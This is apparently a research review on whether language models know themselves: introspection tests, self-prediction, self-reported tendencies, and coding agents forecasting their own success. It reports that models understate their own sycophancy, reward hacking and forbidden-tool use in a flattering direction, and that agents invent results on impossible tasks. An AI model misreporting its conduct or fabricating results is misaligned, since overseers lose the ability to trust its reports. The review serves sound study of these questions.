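Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested what models report about their temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common when it is raised. They prompted four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then classify their own temperature as high or low. The answer was almost always "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a "factual" one, regardless of the actual temperature.

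In a second test, the models judged sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures. They did no better than chance, and no better on their own sentences than on those of other models. Software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network never receives the setting directly. Words to which the network had given low probabilities could still be a clue that the temperature was high. Only the model that wrote the sentence has exactly those probabilities, but the models evidently didn't use them.

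The team proposes a stricter definition of introspection, under which a model's method of learning about itself must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Reporting a fever from a thermometer reading taken while you slept would not qualify, because anyone else who saw the reading could report it just as well. Taken literally, the definition would also exclude the second-character result, because an outsider can run Llama on the prompt and read off the character with about the same amount of computation. The team nevertheless cites that result as evidence of privileged access. Limiting the outsider's computation suits questions about ability, since a forecast is most useful when attempting the task would take a lot of computation.

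### Does a model just resemble itself?

GPT-4o and Llama 70B differ in their training data and design, so GPT-4o may be a poor stand-in for Llama. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a fair test must compare the target with another model that is nearly identical to it. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, and this alone could make it the best predictor of its own answers.

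They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model's internal preference for sentence $S_1$ over $S_2$ is

$$D = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly its answer favoured $S_1$, which we can call $M$. They then correlated the $M$ of each model with the $D$ of every model, including itself. If a model consults its own preferences, its $M$ should match its own $D$ better than that of a near twin.

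A model's answers didn't match its own probabilities significantly better than they matched the probabilities of its base or tuned counterpart, another model in its family, or, for OLMo 2, a version that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The match was significantly worse only with unrelated models. But these models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models also did poorly before such training. A model can also answer a question about grammar from what it has read about grammar, without using its own probabilities.

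In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B respond to, and their results also fit the resemblance argument. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on a 100-point scale and Qwen3 8B scored 70.3, which the team counts as evidence of privileged access. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.1. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B needed an extra layer to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format. It scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the team trained that layer in advance. Much of Llama 3.1 8B's advantage therefore seems to come from its internal format, which closely related models share.

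Lindsey takes a middle position. He thinks models predict themselves better than they predict other models because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't show they are explicitly aware of their own processing. Whether a twin model could have made the same prediction matters little to someone who only wants an accurate one, but it matters more for claims about introspection.

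### Changed prompts and explanations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the outsider test on behaviour found in realistic conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named `max` and `min`, but in one of 30 when they were named `a` and `b`. An automated investigator collected thousands of such cases, and models learned to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour.

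Training made models better at predicting their own answers, and the skill carried over to new kinds of prompt. But when Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on data about themselves and each other, each predicted the other's answers as well as the other did. Trained models also predicted their own answers only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training, predicted them from reading the same conversation.

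Zeng and colleagues obtained similar results using reinforcement learning on a mix of self-prediction tasks, including forecasts of the model's own accuracy. Three open models improved, but Qwen3 8B could predict Llama 3.1 8B's behavior better than Llama could. Self-prediction did have an advantage on one task in the comparison between Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. Without special training, even strong models failed to predict their own answers in simple cases. Adding a misleading statement to a math problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten samples and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, but both models had predicted that their answer would stay the same.

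Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found an advantage by testing explanations instead of predictions. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts what the first would say about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removes:

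$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is one third. Explanations from 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. To test for privileged access, the team replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than the replacements, depending on the family. For Claude 4.5, its own explanations scored 30.2% and the replacements scored 28.0%. The replacements therefore provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Because they always came from other families, the remaining difference could reflect similarity between models in the same family rather than privileged access.

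Explanations also led all five predicting models to the wrong answer in 5% to 15% of cases. GPT-5.2 justified its choice in one moral dilemma with a principle of not intervening, but intervened when the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved. Mayne and colleagues also compared the saved versions of Olmo 3 and found signs that explanations became more informative during post-training. This is the only evidence here about ordinary post-training.

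### What could reconcile the results

The tests differ in how much the answer depends on the particular model. The next animal a model adds to a list is fairly arbitrary, so another model has little basis for predicting it. Hints and misleading parameter names may affect many models in the same way, which makes the effect easier for another model to learn. This would explain why Binder and colleagues found a self-prediction advantage for second characters but not for hints. It can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues did find an advantage on a task with hints.

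The outside models also had different information. Mayne and colleagues' had only given the same answer as the target to the question at hand, while Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on the target's behaviour, which makes an outside model harder for the target to beat. Blandfort found that when both were given a model's measured history, an outside model could predict its behaviour better than the model itself could, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.19.

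Model size may also matter. Binder's clear results came from GPT-4, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, while Karvonen's negative result came from two 8-billion-parameter models. Guo and colleagues also got a positive result from an 8-billion-parameter model, but they mainly tested whether its explanations fitted its current or its former behaviour, not whether an equally trained outside model could explain it as well. Running the second-character test on large models, with near twins as the outside models, would separate these explanations for the differing results, but nobody has done so yet.

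### Predictions without special training

The models that ordinary users question have not been trained to predict their own answers. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that such models predicted their own words and choices somewhat better than other models did on average. This is a weaker result than outperforming the best of those other models would be.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested models current in 2025 on three tasks. In the first, a model listed five words it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it saw a set of words and predicted which had been on its list. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. Ezra and colleagues compare this with 50% for guessing, but most of the words shown were not on the lists, so always answering "no" would also have beaten 50%.

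In the second task, models predicted whether they would answer about 1,000 questions, some of them about crime or other dangerous subjects. Each model then responded to the questions and judged whether its own responses had answered them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions were right only 32% of the time, so it would have done better by predicting the opposite. Nearly every model erred mostly by predicting that it wouldn't answer questions that it then answered. This would be expected if training had taught models to describe themselves as more restricted than they are, but the test didn't include earlier versions of the models that could confirm the cause.

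The third task comes closest to a forecast of ability. Models ranked sets of four exam questions from easiest to hardest for themselves. Questions that the model later answered correctly counted as easier than those it got wrong. Among the correct answers, and likewise among the wrong ones, a shorter response counted as easier. Suppose a model answers questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly in 100, 200 and 300 tokens and gets question 4 wrong. The true order is 1, 2, 3, 4. If the model predicted 1, 4, 2, 3, it put four of the six pairs in the right order and scores 67%.

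Four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and four comparable models without reasoning averaged 68.7%, against 50% for guessing. The reasoning models answered more of the questions correctly (88.2% against 80.1%), so greater ability didn't bring better self-assessment. However, at those success rates, the reasoning models would get both questions right or both wrong in roughly 79% of pairs, and the other models in roughly 68%. In those pairs, the true order depends only on the length of the responses. A model could therefore score well without assessing its own ability, by predicting that algebra questions take more words to answer than geography questions.

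### From one character to a whole task

Predicting a character of its own answer is much easier for a model than predicting whether the answer is correct. The second character of "Fuji" depends only on what the model will write, so a model that can work out the word has all the information it needs. Correctness also depends on the world, so a model that predicts its own wrong answer perfectly may still rate that answer as correct. A model also can't simulate an hour of debugging in one pass through its layers, which makes success on long tasks harder to predict.

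In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) applied the outsider test to ability by training Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer an MMLU question correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. These similar scores are limited evidence against privileged access, because Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done just as well. When the predictors could also see Llama's answer, Qwen did better than Llama, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

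Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so one model can predict another's success from its own. They trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from either its own activations or another model's, then compared them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activations were about 5% more informative for factual questions but had no advantage for mathematics. A model may therefore have some private information about whether it remembers a fact, but none about whether it can solve a problem. Fixing a bug is probably more like solving a math problem than recalling a fact. Even when a model's activations contain information about whether it remembers a fact, the model may not report it, as with planted concepts.

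## Whether a model's self-description is about that model

Users often ask a model about its tendencies, such as how often it gives in when a user disagrees. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model's answers to such questions predict its own behaviour any better than its answers to the same questions about AI systems in general.

They tested nine models but reported twelve, because they counted Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro twice, with and without reasoning. Most of the nine evaluations measure undesirable behaviour, such as lying under pressure, using a forbidden tool, or deciding loan and parole cases differently by race or age. One measures ability, using accuracy in each MMLU subject.

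### From a question to a score

In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in a subject such as astronomy, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is correct. If the model gets 15 questions right at first and then abandons six of those answers, its measured sycophancy rate for astronomy is 40%.

To get a direct self-report, the researchers describe a user objecting to the model's answer and ask the model, in a separate conversation, in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. In a better-informed version, they show the model each actual question with the user's objection and ask what it would do. They average its responses over the 20 astronomy questions to get its prediction for that subject. As a control, they show the same material but ask about "capable AI agents in general". They compare fifteen ways of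 making a prediction, including some that don't involve asking the model, such as averaging the measured rates of the other models.

The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects, or across situations in the other evaluations. Correlation ignores the overall level, so a model that always predicted a tenth of its true rate would score a perfect 1. If a model gave the same number for every subject, the team counted the correlation as 0. Averaged over 93 usable combinations of model and evaluation, the results were:

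| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Model's answer about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Model's answer about itself, with the test items | 0.24 |
| Model's answer about AI agents in general, with the test items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the test items, averaged | 0.35 |
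| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Direct self-reports were almost unrelated to behaviour, partly because many never varied. In the forbidden-tool evaluation, every model gave the same denial for every situation. Asking models which of two situations was more likely to make them act avoided some of these denials and raised the average correlation with behaviour to 0.22.

Showing the test items made both a model's answers about itself and answers about AI agents in general better predictors of its behaviour. With the items shown, the two kinds of answer predicted it about equally well, and the difference of about 0.03 between them could easily be chance (95% interval from −0.10 to 0.03).

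The 0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging several answers cancels out individual mistakes. A fairer test compares a single model's predictions with its own behaviour and with that of each other model. The predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of the others, so they fit its own behaviour only slightly better.

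After the team removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict, the item-based self-predictions still had a correlation of 0.12 with what remained. Most of this correlation came from sycophancy and demographic bias. It could reflect self-knowledge, or a general insight into the test items that the average of the other models misses.

The control also has a weakness, because a model may answer a question about other AI systems by working through the item itself. When the team showed models the exam questions and asked how another, named model would do, the answers fitted the answering model's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Equal scores for questions about "you" and about other AI systems therefore show that asking about "you" brings out no more information specific to the model, but they don't prove that the answers contain none.

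### Predicting accuracy in exam subjects

Of the nine evaluations, the ability evaluation is the closest to asking a model what it can do. Direct self-reports of accuracy by subject had a correlation of only 0.06 with measured accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.29 when the model was asked which of two subjects it would do better in, so it had some usable information that its percentages did not reflect. When the model could see the actual questions, its self-predictions reached 0.43. The average accuracy of the other models, which requires no input from the model itself, had a correlation of 0.83.

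Asking about AI agents in general did no worse here either. Both item-based questions scored 0.40 on rank correlation, which uses only the order of the subjects. In another test, six models predicted their own and each other's accuracy by name, without seeing the questions. Llama 3.3 70B's predictions about itself correlated with its results at 0.07, while the other five models' predictions about it correlated at between 0.29 and 0.50.

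This looks like a clear failure of self-knowledge, but the evaluation leaves very little room for self-knowledge to show. If all models find the same subjects hard, a model that knows its own strengths perfectly will give nearly the same forecast as one that knows only which subjects are hard for everyone. Blandfort and Pawar measure the room available as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others. The ceiling $c$ is the highest correlation that any prediction could reach, given the noise in the measurements. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will often score 70% or 90% on 20 questions. The squared ratio, $(r/c)^2$, is the share of the predictable variation that the other models account for, and the rest is specific to this model. If $r$ were 0.8 and $c$ were 0.9, the specific share would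 be $1 - 0.79$, or 0.21.

For accuracy by subject, the specific share is only about 0.04. Even perfect knowledge of its own distinctive strengths and weaknesses would gain a model almost nothing in this test, so its failure to beat the generic question is little evidence that it lacks such knowledge. The share is much larger for demographic bias (0.76) and for using forbidden tools (0.62), where a lack of self-knowledge would be easier to detect.

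The figure of 0.04 may be too low. The team estimated the noise as if each question were an independent draw with the same chance of success. But all the models answered the same 20 questions per subject, and a hard question stays hard each time. So some of what the estimate treats as noise is predictable, and the true ceiling is higher. With no noise at all, the share specific to each model would be $1 - 0.83^2$, or 0.31, so most of the variation would still be common to all the models.

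Whether the models' forecasts reflect self-knowledge is a separate question from whether they are accurate. The difficulty of the subjects was highly predictable, yet models that could read every question predicted only part of the variation. Someone deciding which subjects to trust a model with would do much better to look up how other models performed than to rely on the model's own forecasts.

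### A shift in the flattering direction

Asking about "you" changed the predicted rates but didn't make them more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, direct predictions were 15 percentage points lower for the model itself than for AI agents in general, and 9 points lower when the model was shown the test items. On the ability evaluation, where a high rate is good, predictions for the model itself were higher, by 7 points from a description and 2 points with the items. Because the shift was toward the better-looking answer in both cases, a general habit of giving low numbers about oneself can't explain it.

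The team added this comparison after seeing the test results. But it had committed beforehand to the simpler claim that models would understate these behaviours overall, and that claim held.

A flattering shift can make a prediction more accurate. When models saw only a description of the exam, they underestimated their own accuracy by 8 points on average and that of AI agents in general by 15, so the more flattering prediction was closer to the truth. Once they could see the questions, they overestimated their own accuracy by 7 points.

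In the reward-hacking evaluation, a model can score higher by choosing an answer it believes is wrong. Models' predictions of how often they would do this themselves were only 2 points too low, while their predictions for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Over all nine evaluations, asking about AI agents in general instead of "you" reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but it did not make individual predictions more accurate. The average error, ignoring direction, rose from 25 points to 27 because more of the predictions were now too high.

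When a model is asked about itself, it tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", and give 0%, but when it is asked about AI agents in general, it estimates how often they give in. The replies suggest that this difference causes the shift. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, the self-prediction was exactly 0 and the generic prediction was above 0 in 27% of cases, and the reverse happened in 3%.

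Explaining what the test measured could make this worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75% from the ordinary description, but 0% when told that this meant picking a wrong answer for points. Such an explanation helped only in the ability evaluation. Predicting exam accuracy doesn't require a model to admit to misconduct, so the results for harmful behaviour may exaggerate how far models distort reports of their abilities.

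### Larger models and extra training

The larger models were not clearly better at predicting themselves. Blandfort and Pawar compared six small and medium models with the three larger ones on the four evaluations that don't involve acting as an agent. Direct self-reports from the larger models scored 0.02 higher, but the 95% interval, from −0.12 to 0.17, is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, models with higher MMLU accuracy tended to give better direct self-reports (correlation 0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance.

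The team also tried to train self-knowledge into four models. The target was each model's tendency to say yes, measured as how much more often it affirms a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". In each training example, the model saw several questions of one kind and had to say how many of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct reply was the model's own measured rate.

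All four models became much better at predicting this tendency on new kinds of question, but the training also changed the tendency. Gemma 4 31B changed little, and its predictions fitted its old and new behaviour about equally well (0.94 and 0.95). Qwen2.5 72B changed more, and its predictions fitted its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85), so they were already partly out of date.

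Llama 3.3 70B changed most. After training, its predictions matched its new behaviour at 0.93 and its old behaviour at 0.74. These published figures suggest that it describes its current self, although the paper says that it partly describes the model it used to be. The figures are closer to Guo and colleagues' finding that a model's explanations changed along with its behaviour.

Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. After training, the correlation between Gemma's direct self-reports about demographic bias and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But training also made Gemma behave more like the other models, so the correlation between their average behaviour and Gemma's rose by 0.12. Only the remaining 0.29 could reflect self-knowledge, and no similar gain appeared consistently for self-reports about ability.

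Training Llama to predict single replies did little to improve its reports of its overall tendencies. After Blandfort and Pawar trained it on 30,000 examples in the style of Binder and colleagues, its accuracy at predicting properties of one reply rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its direct self-reports on the evaluations barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that the next reply is already present in the network's activity when the model reads a prompt, so training only has to connect that activity to an answer. In their view, a rate over many situations isn't present in any one pass, so the model can only memorize it as a fact. They propose experiments that could test this interpretation.

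### Where the description comes from

Blandfort and Pawar think models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that nothing in pretraining or preference training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. This would explain why a model's answers about itself predict other models' behavior almost as well as its own. But the study tested only finished models, so it can't show whether the general picture came from web pages or from post-training dialogues, or whether post-training caused the flattering shift.

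In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on a related kind of self-description. They gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 open models and obtained usable scores for 67 pairs. Half the items describe a warm and engaged inner life ("even little things can make me happy"), and the other half describe distress, loss of control or suspect ambitions ("gaining power is one of my ambitions").

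On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the warm items was 0.20 higher after post-training. It rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, and the average rose for each of the 11 organizations that made the models. Agreement with the distress items rose by only 0.04 on average, with large changes in both directions. A general tendency to agree more would probably have raised both scores, so the increase for the warm items looks more specific than a general tendency to agree.

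Post-training may not explain the whole difference between the base and tuned models. The base models received a plain prompt and could reply only with a number on the scale, while the tuned models received the chat format and could refuse. Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that their figures combine the effects of post-training and this change in setup. In Šekrst's study of OLMo 2, most of the new self-description disappeared when the tuned model received plain text, so the format could matter a great deal here too.

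The questionnaire results also suggest that post-training may not have created the flattering shift from nothing. The team had each model answer a second time as a simulated person. Base models already agreed with the distress items more for the person than for themselves, by 0.09 on average. Post-training widened this gap sharply in some models. In Qwen3.5 35B, it went from −0.02 to 0.37, as the model's agreement with the distress items about itself fell from 0.47 to 0.08. These results support only the possibility that post-training amplifies a tendency the base model already has, because the team compared each model with a simulated person rather than with other AI systems and didn't check the answers against behaviour.

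A shared picture of AI assistants can't be the whole explanation either, because models describe themselves differently from one another. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, and the resulting profiles were stable and differed between models. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample.

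If the profiles were accurate, people should have rated the models that called themselves cautious as cautious. Averaged over five traits, the correlation with people's ratings was only 0.09 for self-descriptions, compared with 0.51 for the model judges. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Noise in the human ratings limited the possible correlations to a maximum of 0.55 to 0.78, still far above 0.09. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, although its 95% interval included zero.

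Contreras suggests that post-training gives models a coherent way of describing themselves as a "helpful assistant" without tying that description to their behavior. The study included only finished models, so it can't test this. It does show a risk in using one model to check another's self-description. On a broad trait that resembles being a good assistant, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by model judges and at 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference is barely statistically significant, but a developer who relied on the judges alone would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

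## Coding agents that forecast their own success

A model's forecast about one coding task is easier to check than its description of its general tendencies, because running tests can show whether it succeeded. The forecast is also closer to what a programmer wants to know when she asks whether a model can fix her bug.

### Forecasts before a single attempt

Barkan and colleagues showed Llama, GPT and Claude models each task in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python problems with tests, and asked how likely they were to solve it in one attempt. The prompt warned that failing a task the model had said it could solve would be "a very costly mistake". The models then tried the tasks in separate conversations.

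Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, despite the warning. Most still ranked the tasks better than chance, giving higher forecasts on average to those they went on to solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, so getting better at coding doesn't automatically make a model better at forecasting its own success. Changes in Anthropic's post-training could explain the Claude trend, but so could differences in size and pretraining data between successive models.

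### Contracts that penalize failure

In a second experiment, each model received nine contract offers in a row. Each contract paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for an incorrect one. The model gave its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it attempted the task and learned whether its solution was correct. Everything from earlier contracts stayed in the conversation.

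The tasks came from two pools, 271 that all the tested models had solved and 193 that they had all failed. A sequence of nine contracts has $2^9 = 512$ possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks. The experiment used each pattern once, so half of the contracts at every position were solvable. A model that accepted every contract would break even, and one that accepted only the solvable ones would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

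Suppose a model earns $1 for completing a contract and loses $1 for failing, and it estimates its chance of success at 80%. By that forecast, accepting earns 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60 on average, so it should accept. If it completes only half of the contracts it rates at 80%, it earns 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 = $0 on average. If it completes 40% of them, it loses an average of $0.20 per contract because its forecast is too high, even though accepting is sensible given that forecast.

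GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices over the nine contracts and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. Yet every model's average forecast of success stayed above 50%, although it could complete only half of the contracts.

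The models that earned more had barely improved at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. With half of the contracts solvable, the average profit per contract is

$$\frac{a_s - a_u}{2}$$

where $a_s$ is the share of solvable contracts the model accepts and $a_u$ the share of unsolvable ones. A model that accepts 96% of the solvable contracts and 90% of the unsolvable ones earns 3 cents per contract. If it becomes choosier and accepts 60% and 40%, it earns 10 cents, and it can do this without ranking tasks any better. All it has to do is demand a higher forecast before it accepts.

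Barkan and colleagues call the models' decisions approximately rational because most of them fit a threshold, with the model accepting above a certain forecast and declining below it. The threshold also shows how a model weighs gains against losses. At the threshold $p$, a model with wealth $w$ should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

where $u$ measures how much the model values each level of wealth. If a model that has earned nothing yet has a threshold of 70%, and we set $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$, then $u(-1)$ is about −2.3. Losing a dollar counts 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this sense, which explains why a small drop in their forecasts could lead them to decline many more contracts.

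The evidence for rationality is weaker than it sounds. The models wrote the forecast and the decision on a single line, with the forecast first, so the decision could follow from the number they had just written. The choices of a model that accepts nearly every contract will also fit a threshold rule almost automatically. The apparent risk aversion could come from the prompt, which told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, or from models somehow discounting their own inflated forecasts.

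The contracts also don't show whether a model can judge its own abilities in particular. Every model had solved all the tasks in one pool and failed all those in the other, so a model could earn the full profit just by recognizing which tasks are generally hard.

In longer work, agents that recognize a problem don't always make the right decision. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, altered command-line tasks so that nobody could complete them properly, for example by asking an agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks, but it abandoned the task for the right reason without inventing a result in only 26. These tasks test whether an agent notices that a job is impossible rather than whether it knows the limits of its own skill, but the results suggest that the close link between forecasts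 and choices in the contract experiment may not hold for agents partway through a job.

### Forecasts during the work

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's forecasts to improve as it read the code and tried changes, because it would have more information than the task description alone provides. They ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a real issue in an existing code repository. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a script, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the models in the prompt that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

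All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. At first they got better at telling successes from failures, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve. Their confidence then rose slowly on tasks they would fail too, and by the later steps they were worse at telling the two apart than at the start. Only four of the ten models gave estimates after submission that ranked tasks significantly better than their estimates after the first tool call. The reasoning models, which think at length before acting, did no better than the rest.

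*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* tested three newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes an average of 107 lines across four files. One copy of each model attempted the task, and another copy, which could read files but not run or change anything, estimated its chance of success. The table gives the average forecast at each point, with the AUROC in brackets.

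| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Reviewing the finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
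| Reviewing it to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Claude's 17% is the one average in the table that falls below the true rate. It looks like healthy doubt, but Claude's forecasts fell in 97% of its runs, whether the patch later passed or failed. The odds of success after seeing a fall are

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{fall})}{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{fall})} = \frac{P(\text{fall}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{fall}\mid\text{failure})} \times \frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})}$$

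If falls in confidence are equally common in successes and failures, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds stay at 27 to 73. A programmer who stopped every run with falling confidence would stop the same proportion of good runs as bad ones. Claude's average error shrank from 31 points too high to 10 points too low, but its forecasts had become almost useless for deciding which runs to stop. The size of the fall was slightly misleading, because confidence dropped more on average in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points).

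When Claude reviewed the finished patches, its average forecast jumped back to 61%. The chance of success had presumably not changed much, so the forecasts may depend on how complete the work looks. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed, because the prompt used during the work included an instruction to look for signs of confusion.

Claude models grew more confident in one of the two studies and less confident in the other. The studies used different Claude models. They also differed in that Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while the later study questioned a fresh copy reading another agent's transcript. Tuned models tend to give higher confidence to answers in their own turn of a conversation, which might explain part of the difference.

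Forecasts made during a task can also fail because the agent later changes its approach, as happens with agents that search the web. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult research questions and state their confidence at every step. The AUROC of that confidence averaged 0.85 at the last step but was no higher than 0.60 halfway through. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, and confidence in an abandoned line is a poor guide to whether the final answer is correct. Confidence became more informative after the last change of direction.

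The high score at the last step contrasts with the coding reviews, which reached at most 0.64. Finished code may be harder to judge because a coding agent has to guess what hidden tests will require, whereas a search agent can often check a candidate answer against every clue in the question.

### Reviewing the finished patch

Forecasts made before the work began had a higher AUROC than ordinary reviews of the finished patch in all three models, even though the reviewer had more information. On one task involving a new dark-mode setting for a web browser, the agent forecast a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of an internal option. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. A well-written patch may distract the reviewer from what made the task difficult.

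With 100 tasks per model and as few as 22 successes, none of these differences is statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards, so both results are barely distinguishable from guessing. The paper also concludes that forecasts made beforehand are better calibrated, but that is clear only for GPT-5.2-Codex. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99% and were far worse calibrated than its reviews afterwards.

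Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch that added a field to a list of data to fetch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25% because another function would still leave the field out of the output, and the patch did fail.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction to look for bugs lowered forecasts by about the same amount for good patches (11 points) and bad ones (12 points). Subtracting a constant from every forecast would have had much the same effect at no extra cost. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points for bad patches and 5 for good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. A useful review should lower forecasts more for bad patches, as these did, but the differences could be due to chance. The instruction also more than doubled the cost of a review, from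 $0.23 to $0.52. Even with it, no model got a better Brier score than it would have by answering "50%" every time.

These reviews are only partly self-reports, because the reviewer judges a "proposed patch" and may not treat it as its own work. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. So a simple preference for their own work can't explain why all the forecasts are too high.

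The measured success rates are also uncertain. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct patches or check for things the task never mentioned, so an agent can be right to expect success and still fail. If 30 of the 100 tasks were broken in this way and every model's patches had been wrongly rejected on all of them, the corrected success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the 73%, 77% and 61% that the reviewers predicted. This is an extreme assumption, since some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient. Broken tasks probably explain some of the overconfidence, but not all of it. They also make outcomes harder to predict, which would lower every AUROC.

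OpenAI also found flaws in SWE-bench Verified, so the same caution applies to the tool-call experiment.

### Asking about effort and ability

A model might have useful information about its chances of success that a question about confidence doesn't reveal. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) with 12 models and 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding. After answering, each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things, including the effort the task had taken and its ability to do it. The researchers reversed the effort scores, so low effort counted as a prediction of success.

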